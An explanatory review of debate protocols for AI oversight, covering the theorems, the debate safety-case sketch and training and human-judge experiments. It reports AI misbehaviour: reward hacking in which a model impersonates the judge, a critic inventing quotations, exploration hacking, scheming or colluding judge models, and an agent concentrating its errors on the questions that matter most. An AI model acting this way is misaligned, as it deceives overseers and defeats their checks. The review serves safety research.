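RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are, and no known practical method can find them. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in two and makes the same claim about each part. They end up with a small range that almost certainly contains no factor, and the judge sees that Alice is right about it.

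Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it with feasible computation. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could probably convince a judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the primality test. What happened in their experiments worried them more.

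Those experiments used physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help. The team changed the rules to deal with evasive answers, misleading implications and ambiguous wording, but debaters defending wrong answers then found a strategy that the new rules didn't stop. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it worked for every physics question they had been studying.

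The strategy is to rely on subclaims that are about as likely to be true as false. In a purely logical version, a debater who wants to defend a false claim F picks some unrelated statement A that nobody in the debate can settle, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false, but no one can say which. The debater then uses another unsettled statement B to split the claim "A is true" into "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A", and splits the second claim in the same way. This gives four claims, and still exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who examines one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

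An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one. In one comparison, the honest argument trees had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The two sides' probabilities for a final claim differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%), and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. A critic of a correct argument can also claim that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge always believes this critic, true answers that need long arguments will lose, but if the judge never does, obfuscated arguments will win.

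The experiments show that people can produce such arguments in ordinary language. They are weaker evidence that other experts couldn't have found the flaws, because the team had not tested this systematically, according to a reply under the post.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a complexity class much like NP except that the checker may use random choices and make occasional errors. Roughly speaking, somebody has to be able to write out the whole argument. Experts often can't, because their trust in their concepts comes from experience. They may be justified in being 90% confident without an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

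### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate accepts this limit and asks how little of the written argument a human has to check. Its simplest version assumes that O always gives the same answer to the same query, and that Alice and Bob both have instructions for a computation of T steps, some of which consult O. The moves are:

1. Alice carries out the computation and writes down every step.
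2. Bob goes through the steps and names one that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking the human if necessary.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest player always wins. That player needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, while the human answers a fixed number of queries however large T is. The dishonest player may have unlimited computing power. (The judge has to be able to read selected parts of the record and question separate copies of the players, as in cross-examination.)

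Obfuscation fails here because Alice has written out all T steps. If she has lied, the lie is in one of them, and Bob can check them all. For RSA-2048, Alice would have to write down a check of every possible factor, which she can't do.

The theorem extends to problems where Alice also has to find the solution. She proposes a plan and writes out a complete argument for it, and the game then checks the argument. To produce a large program this way, she would have to document how and why every part works, even the parts nobody disputes.

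Real people don't always give the same answer, so a further version lets O's answer to each query be random, with a fixed probability of yes. For example, in a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks many raters and compares the share who say yes with 75%. At steps that depend on chance, Alice and Bob generate the random number jointly, so that neither can control the result.

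Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing each of O's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with T. An honest player with a correct claim wins with probability at least 3/5, a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. They also checked a version of this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

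The required number of human judgements doesn't grow, but it can still be large. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. (The Lean version has different constants.) So the theorem is useful for understanding how the number of samples scales, but not for planning how many to collect in practice.

Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the AI players can predict human judgement very accurately on any query, and that a person could in principle verify the complete argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the protocol could tolerate an oracle that answers some queries incorrectly.

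### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

A protocol that never expands the whole argument has to cope with obfuscation in some other way. In the one proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each of them is. A debate runs as follows:

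1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw from Bob's probability decides whether Alice gets a small initial reward, which she receives if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
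4. A trusted random process draws one combination from Bob's distribution and works out what it implies for the question. Alice gains if, on average, this departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the game repeats with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the new starting point.
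6. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim, and the players' rewards depend on how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer.

Suppose Alice has split the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges, and neither player knows which one holds the smaller factor. Bob can give each range a probability of 1/10. Alice wins a substantial reward only if she can choose a range where he is badly wrong. She has no way to do that, so her obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage over him.

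The theorem has two parts. For completeness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Alice can correctly answer every subquestion that comes up, and that her argument is stable. She can then secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. For soundness, they show that for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, with not too much more computing power than hers, who holds her average payoff to at most

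(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an allowance that Bob can shrink by using more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest Alice can earn 0.0625, while an Alice who is right 90% of the time gets at most about 0.056. Her average payoff is therefore a measurable sign of whether training has worked, provided that Bob is playing well.

Soundness doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable. If the argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct, so instability can make the protocol reject true answers but doesn't make it accept false ones.

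Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into a claim about Alice's answers by using a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and chooses the best one given that Bob will make his best reply. In every near-equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that the assumptions about her knowledge and her argument's stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.

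For a claim to cover 99% of questions, the assumptions must hold on far more than 99% of them. Such a claim requires ε = 0.2%, so with d = 3, each assumption may fail on at most one question in 8,000 if ρ = 2, and on at most one in five million if ρ = 10.

Bob's side of the theorem has difficulties too. The bound on his computation contains the factor q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims considered at a time. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. It shows that a fairly small Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this among its open problems and suggests that an exponential-time construction is probably unavoidable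 without further assumptions.

### Stability, or how errors add up

Suppose an argument depends on all of 1,000 subclaims, all of them true, and a judge has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance that the judge makes no mistake is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004, so even a good judge will nearly always reject the conclusion of this correct argument.

Now suppose the conclusion needs only a majority of the same 1,000 subclaims. The judge will typically get about ten wrong, which makes no difference. The chance of getting at least 500 wrong is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰.

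The formal definition allows errors to be correlated. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. When the conclusion needs all 1,000 subclaims, ρ is 1,000, because a different subclaim could fail each time. When the conclusion needs only a majority of 1,000 true subclaims, ρ is 2. In the worst case, errors come in batches of 500, perhaps because half of the studies used the same faulty instrument. A 1% error rate per subclaim then allows the majority to be wrong 2% of the time, which is tolerable but far more than the roughly 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰ for independent errors.

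Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. Here it takes fewer errors to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4.

Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If each claim splits into ten subclaims at each of three levels, a full argument has 1,000 final claims. If every level needs all ten subclaims, ρ^d is 10³ = 1,000. Getting a useful training signal may then take on the order of 1,000 debates, which is no better than choosing claims at random. If every level needs only a majority of ten true subclaims, ρ^d is 2³ = 8.

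The original 2025 version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the unconditional probability that each subclaim is wrong. It is still unclear how often real arguments would satisfy the stability condition.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the less exact ones. That would help, but AISI expects most practical arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, a debater may first have to interpret the question, and everything after that is useless if the interpretation is wrong. The theorems treat such steps as known to all the players, which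 AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### Doing without the second player

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They show that for some computations a single untrusted prover is enough.

Computer scientists have long known that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE claim, given a complete mathematical description of the problem. But the proof fails when the computation can consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box in this setting. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, roughly, the prover commits to a complete list of queries and answers and proves cryptographically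 that this list leads to the claimed result. The prover then reveals a random sample of entries for the verifier to check with the human.

Suppose that a conclusion remains correct when up to 10% of its 1,000 subclaims are wrong. The verifier can then rely on a random sample, because a prover who falsifies more than 10% has only about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 random checks. But if the conclusion needs every subclaim, a single error can make it wrong, and the verifier would have to check all 1,000. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can handle every computation that uses an oracle. Doubly-efficient debate adds a second player, Bob, who can point the verifier straight to the one false step.

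The single-prover theorem is easier to apply than the debate theorems because it needs no assumption about equilibrium. It still assumes that somebody has specified the computation and that O's answers are the right standard. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people, but this doesn't remove errors that people share. AISI's list of open problems includes how to stop debaters from steering the human towards questions that exploit such errors.

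In the table, "polynomial" means polynomial time, and the entries for the players describe what an honest player needs unless stated otherwise.

| Theorem | Players' computing power | Model of the human | Equilibrium assumed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic debate | Unlimited | Polynomial-time algorithm, chosen for the problem | Optimal play | Debate decides every PSPACE problem |
| Debate with cross-examination | Unlimited | Polynomial-time algorithm, chosen for the problem | Optimal play | Debate decides every NEXP problem |
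| Weak HCH | Enough to match an exponentially deep tree | Polynomial-time algorithm, copied exactly | None; there is no game | The tree solves every EXP problem |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | Polynomial; the dishonest player may be unlimited | Oracle that always gives the same answer to a query | None; the honest strategy beats any opponent | A fixed number of human judgements verifies any polynomial-time computation |
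| Doubly-efficient debate, random answers | Polynomial if K is; the dishonest player may be unlimited | Oracle that answers with fixed probabilities | None; the honest strategy does well against any opponent | Human judgements in proportion to K² verify a K-Lipschitz computation, with a bounded chance of error |
| Prover-estimator debate | Limited for both, with more for Bob than for Alice | Oracle that always gives the same answer to a query | Near-Stackelberg, with Alice committing first | Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions, if she can answer the subquestions and her arguments are stable |
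| Single-prover proof | Polynomial; some versions allow an unlimited dishonest prover | Oracle that always gives the same answer to a query | None; there is only one player | Spot checks verify any computation that is robust to a small fraction of wrong answers |

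## Do those proofs hold for the network that training produces?

The debate theorems cover a trained network only if training ended near good play and the judge rewarded the right things along the way. The debate safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues lists the conditions this depends on, so we can check them one at a time.

An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process with enough resources (data quality, time, network capacity) yields a system that meets a specification. AISI favours such proofs because tests on today's models may be too weak as evidence about future ones, while full formal verification may be too hard. But a developer can't learn from such a proof whether a particular run had enough resources, so she needs separate evidence about the run.

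### From an imagined computation to a deployed agent

Buhl and colleagues use a letter for each part of the argument:

- M is the imagined computation whose answers serve as the standard.
- H is human judgement, which could be the average of several people.
- S is a model that simulates H and decides who wins the training debates.
- E is any approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning a pair of policies such that neither player could gain much by switching to any other policy.
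- T is the training method, such as stochastic gradient descent.
- A is the trained agent that the company deploys.

The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, and it runs for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take humans one to two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy of the system answers their questions directly but can't run code, and it would need a similar safety case of its own.

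The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached E.
2. In E, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't drift above a somewhat larger fraction ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim goes through M. If the answers in E match those of M, and M's answers are mostly true, then so are the system's. The links have very different kinds of support:

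| Link | What has to be true | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| M to the truth | M's answers are mostly true, even after small perturbations | Informal arguments; nothing for the part about perturbations |
| H to the truth | People's systematic errors are small enough | Experiments, with discouraging error rates |
| S to H | The simulated judge agrees with the people it simulates | Indirect experiments only |
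| E to M | Near-best play reproduces M's answers | A proof, with strong assumptions |
| T to E | Training finds E | A few experiments; nothing that rules out exploration hacking |
| A to E during deployment | Continued training keeps the error rate down | A theoretical bound on average losses, if the reward is right |
| A's errors to actual harm | Serious harm takes more bad actions than A can get away with | An outline of an argument |

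Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch before there was a proof linking E to M. The prover-estimator theorem now supplies one, provided that the arguments are stable and the prover can answer the subquestions.

Even a perfect match with M would leave some problems. A debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, making an invalid argument look valid. M consults judges about the final claims and might miss this. Cross-examination would catch it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination. There may also be truths that nobody can defend step by step. A plausible example is an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work, which matters for a system whose job is research. The first problem could make the system accept falsehoods, while the second mostly makes it less useful.

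### Convergence is weaker than equilibrium

A training run has converged when further training barely changes the score. Equilibrium is a much stricter condition, because it requires that neither player could do noticeably better with any other policy, including policies that training has never tried.

Suppose Bob, the critic, has learned to win some debates by complaining about ambiguous wording. Every small adjustment to this habit makes him win less often, so training doesn't change it. He would win far more often by checking the arithmetic, but he would first have to pass through policies that do both things badly. This is a local equilibrium, and its reward curve looks as flat as it would at a global one.

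Buhl and colleagues therefore divide the first claim into three parts. One is that a suitable pair of models exists, with realistic limits on computing power. The prover-estimator theorem partly supports this by showing that a good enough Bob exists, though not how to find him. Another is that training has reached a local equilibrium. As evidence, they would look for diminishing returns from further training and for outputs that seem at least roughly reasonable.

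There is little evidence for the remaining part, that this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but they acknowledge that debate between language models isn't such a game. They have no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a local optimum. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of the training process to manipulate its own weight updates, by assuming that the system isn't extremely superhuman. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists as open questions whether researchers can use theory to detect that models are at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate guarantees that debate training converges to an equilibrium in which honesty is the best strategy.

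Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, though they call this "mostly a hunch". Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model has tried and been rewarded for. If a debater uses some winning counterargument in one debate out of a million, and training runs for 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that the counterargument never appears. This can happen by accident, but in exploration hacking the model does it strategically, for example by withholding an argument to keep people from learning about it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models deliberately trained to resist reinforcement learning in this way can succeed, although monitoring could detect them. The failure is therefore possible, but we don't know how likely it is to arise without such training.

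### Forgone reward instead of scheming

To rule out exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Write J(a, b) for Alice's average reward when her policy is a and Bob's is b. One way to state the guarantee for Alice is that, for every policy a′ that the network could have learned,

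J(a′, b) − J(a, b) ≤ δ

where δ is some small amount of reward. Bob needs a matching condition.

They prefer this to a claim that the system isn't "scheming", which they consider hard to conceptualise and formalise. Such a claim would require defining what the system wants, what it believes about its training and whether it intends to deceive anyone, all of which are difficult to define for a set of weights. Policies and rewards are already part of the training set-up. If a model gives up hardly any reward, the reward is probably shaping its behaviour in training, whatever its motives are.

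This is more precise, but the inequality covers policies that nobody has seen, and most tests can only show that the forgone reward is at least some amount. One suggested test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Bob starts winning much more, the pair wasn't at equilibrium. If he doesn't, there may be no better strategy, or the extra training may have missed it just as the original training did. Other suggestions are to train a separate model to predict the returns from exploration, or to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much the best improves on the average. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new techniques that look inside the network.

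A model could also earn full reward in training and then behave differently once deployed. The guarantee wouldn't exclude this model, because it would lose no reward during training, so the third claim has to cover this case.

Exploration guarantees are useful only if the reward is right. If the judge has blind spots, a more thorough search for reward will find more of them.

### Training language models to debate

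Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward by judging the outputs. Reward hacking is when the trained model learns to exploit errors in that reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

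In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In debate, Bob writes a critique of the solution, and the judge reads both before deciding. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share r of votes that go to her, and Bob's is 1 − r. One network plays both roles with different prompts.

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, where Bob also took part, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate, and 77.3% when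 the reward came from the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two, but that gap is only 4.7 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider it more important that accuracy lasted. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so she doesn't know when to stop training.

They got these results only after limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost all prompts because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.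 Alice used her rebuttal partly to make accusations and write in capital letters, but allowing her one still restored much of the lost accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also ran an experiment with some relevance to misaligned models. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. However, an instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than a disposition that a model has learned, and they describe the test as relatively mild.

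One test of whether training had stabilised matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Both improved at first, but after about 40% of the run neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies. This is consistent with training being near an equilibrium, but also with a local equilibrium. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to classify solutions accurately when his reward came from the correct answers, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. So the network could detect more errors than it could get this judge to accept.

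The game was also much simpler than the ones in the theorems. It had a solution, a critique and sometimes a rebuttal, but no recursion into subclaims. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and finding a flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle that. A judge who spots a flaw may still have to solve the problem herself, which loses some of debate's theoretical advantage.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested a setup closer to the prover-estimator protocol, but with much smaller models. The prover broke claims about a long text into subclaims, the estimator gave probabilities, and a stronger language model checked the final claims. Guan and Hou trained both players from a one-billion-parameter model for up to 100 rounds, and also tried models with three and eight billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the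 prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero.

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't reliably produce equilibria that training can find, and they consider the failure structural. Their results don't support such a strong conclusion, because the prover hardly changed during training, its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim, and the debates were shallow. A run like this gives little evidence about where successful training would end up. The experiment does suggest that models need to be able to break up claims sensibly before the incentives can have any effect.

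### Human judges

Random mistakes by the judge should mostly average out over training. If a judge picks the wrong side in a random 10% of debates, the honest side still wins nine times out of ten, so training still rewards honesty. A systematic error, such as always preferring the more confident speaker, doesn't average out, because training rewards confidence every time. Buhl and colleagues therefore need H to have bounded systematic error with respect to reality, and S to have bounded systematic error with respect to H. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

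In early debate experiments with language models, the judges usually lacked some of the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They did better with two opposed debaters than with a single adviser, and human judges did better than language models in every format. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single adviser produced no such gain. Some of the benefit probably comes from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't otherwise see. Early results were much more mixed when judges had the same information as the debaters.

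Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, in three turns each of up to 100 words. Neither side had a hidden text. Each human judge chose a statement before the debate and again after it. The human experiments had 507 participants in total.

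The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be chance. A weighted vote among several judges after a debate did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly helped, but judges were still wrong on 42% of questions after a debate, and guessing between the two options would be wrong on 50%. That is far from the bounded error that the safety case needs. The test was hard because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The debates were also short, and nobody had trained the debaters for the game, though trained debaters might use their skill to mislead.

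Buhl and colleagues limit their agent to questions about AI research, where they expect less moral and emotional bias, though people would still make ordinary reasoning mistakes. They suggest trial debates on questions with known answers. A good result in mathematics might not carry over to questions nobody can check, and it's unclear how low the error rate would need to be.

AISI researchers have proposed replacing the assumption that human errors are unbiased with a weaker one, that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of the queries the protocol might put to them. The protocol would then check whether anyone could reverse the final answer by choosing which queries people get wrong. If so, it would report the answer as uncertain.

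For example, suppose a conclusion depends on the majority of 1,000 human judgements, and ε is 1%, so any ten could be wrong. If the judgements split 700 to 300, the conclusion stands whichever ten are wrong. If they split 504 to 496, five wrong judgements are enough to reverse it, and the protocol should give no answer. Requiring the conclusion to survive any ten errors is close to the robustness condition that lets a single prover replace a debate. This requirement allows for shared biases as well as random slips, if they affect few enough queries. Somebody still has to justify the value of ε, and the protocol may report uncertainty on many of the questions people most want answered.

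### Simulated judges and learned imitation

Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so a model, S, has to stand in for the human judges, H. If H is wrong on a fraction h of a fixed set of queries, and S disagrees with H on a fraction s of them, then S is wrong on at most h + s of them. But the set changes during training. If S agrees with people on 99.9% of sample debates, a debater trained against S has an incentive to produce more debates like the remaining 0.1%. This shift can be large. Impersonating the judge would be rare in ordinary solutions, but it came to appear in nearly all the solutions in Kenton and colleagues' baseline.

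Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker language model to judge a stronger one. They did no training, and used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its own answer without a critic. The score in the table is macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything.

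| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, which could be chance |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, which could be chance |

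In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique supplied nearly all the benefit. The theorems, however, depend on many rounds, each narrowing the dispute. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped when the judge was weak, so extra rounds may matter more for judges who can't work out the answer themselves.

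None of these experiments directly measures how well S imitates H. Carro and colleagues come nearest, because they also used language models as judges. Without any prompting to adopt false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a fall that could be chance). A faithful simulation of the human judges would have started near 41% and ended near 58%. Nobody had trained these models to predict the participants, so the results don't show that such a simulation is impossible, only that a capable language model isn't automatically a good stand-in for a person. Even if the model is more accurate than people, we can infer little about its reliability from evidence about theirs, so the developer would need some other reason to trust it on questions that nobody can check.

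Researchers also dispute whether a learned imitation of a person would be safe even if it matched her answers on every test. The argument that it would be safe is that if we would let the person judge debates, we should also accept a model that gives the verdicts she would give. Training the model to predict her verdicts also doesn't reward it for persuading anyone or making a particular side win.

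The argument against is that the developer can compare the model with the person only on the examples available. As UK AISI points out, infinitely many functions can match the same training data and differ elsewhere. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies built in by its design and training method. A model that predicts a person in detail may work quite differently inside from that person and may have abilities the person lacks. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging.

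Much of this disagreement is about where the imitation's errors would fall. A low average error rate is reassuring if the errors resemble the slips of a tired person, but not if they are concentrated in the cases where a wrong verdict would do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues would try to show with tests that the judge isn't capable of scheming, but they consider it an open question whether this would work for a sufficiently capable judge. A model that is too weak to scheme may also be too weak to predict an expert. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next, which keeps the gap in ability small but leaves open how far errors would carry over between generations.

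### Ten wrong answers

Suppose all of this works, and the agent is wrong only 0.1% of the time, or about 10 times in 10,000 answers. The theorems limit how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. If the errors fall at random, most of them will probably be slips in unrelated places. If the agent can choose where they fall, it could give wrong answers to the 10 questions that matter most.

Buhl and colleagues write Z for the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, and it takes five bad actions in the same run to ruin a research paper without anyone noticing, so Z is 5. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1%, the chance of five or more in one run is about 0.4%. A system with the same error rate that chooses where to put its errors can make five in each of two runs and none in the other eight, which ruins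 two papers for certain. So the safety case needs a limit on errors within each run, not just on the average over many runs.

Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the reward signal fails, so they treat every error as the worst possible and try to make Z larger than the agent can reach. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs, although copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating. A "checker" version of the model also debates the finished paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a serious flaw, three debates would all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the judge has a blind spot for that kind of flaw, all three debates will miss it.

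Training continues during deployment, so that the agent keeps facing the same pressure towards correct answers. This is the basis for the third claim. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of the order

O(ρk√T)

The symbols have new meanings here:

- ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, measured against what an aligned system would have achieved.
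- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.
- T is the total number of decisions.
- O(…) means that the bound holds up to a constant factor.

A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. The network can make roughly k bad decisions before retraining can correct its behaviour, and together they can lose up to ρk of that value.

With k = 10 and a million decisions, the bound, ignoring its constant factor, is 10 × 1,000 × ρ = 10,000ρ. That is 1% of the loss if every decision went as badly as possible. With only 100 decisions, the bound is 10 × 10 × ρ = 100ρ, which equals the worst case and so guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only when the number of decisions, T, is much larger than k².

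No real training objective is perfect, so the trained system may still make mistakes at some rate ε′. Buhl and colleagues add a second term for these mistakes, which gives O(ρk√T + ρε′T). At ε′ = 0.1%, the extra term for a million decisions is 1,000ρ. It grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, so further training on the same objective doesn't remove it.

### Why the argument fails in high-stakes settings

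The fourth claim fails because, in a high-stakes setting, one bad decision can do large-scale damage. Then ρ alone is comparable to everything at stake, and the bound allows for losing all of it. An error rate of 0.1% offers little protection, because the chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error is only about 37% if errors are independent.

The third claim fails too. Retraining corrects a behaviour only after it has appeared, which is too late if the first instance is catastrophic. A model could make an irreversible harmful decision even if it behaved well on every decision that led to retraining. To rule this out, the developer would need a guarantee about individual decisions in conditions that training never covered. UK AISI notes that online training gives only an average-case bound, so single errors can still occur.

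Buhl and colleagues offer some tentative ideas for extending the argument, but are far from confident that they will work. The system could generate many candidate actions and debate them before taking any, so that a bad action does no harm if the debate catches it. Developers might be able to find the situations in which a model would misbehave and train on them in advance. The most serious errors may also be the easiest for people to recognise, in which case the errors that remain would tend to be minor. Screening candidate actions has the same weakness as repeated debates about a paper, because a judge with a blind spot can approve the same bad action every time.

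Until somebody solves this, the sketch applies only where developers can keep the stakes low. Buhl and colleagues think such settings could still include important work, such as having early, carefully contained systems do the alignment research needed for more dangerous ones.

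## Do theorems about ideal rational agents describe trained networks?

The debate theorems describe players in one training game. An older body of theory, often called agent foundations, studies rational agents in general. In the standard model, an agent has a utility function U, which gives each outcome s a number, and a probability P(s | a) of each outcome s after each action a. It takes the action with the highest expected utility:

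a* = argmax_a Σ_s P(s | a) U(s)

A trained network also turns inputs into actions, but its weights aren't divided into a U, a P and a rule for combining them. To apply a theorem that assumes these parts, a researcher has to find them in the network or show that the network behaves as if it had them. Other theorems assume only a level of performance, such as success on 90% of a stated set of tasks. An evaluator can check this without examining the weights, by giving the network the tasks and counting its successes.

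### Why most rewards favour staying switched on

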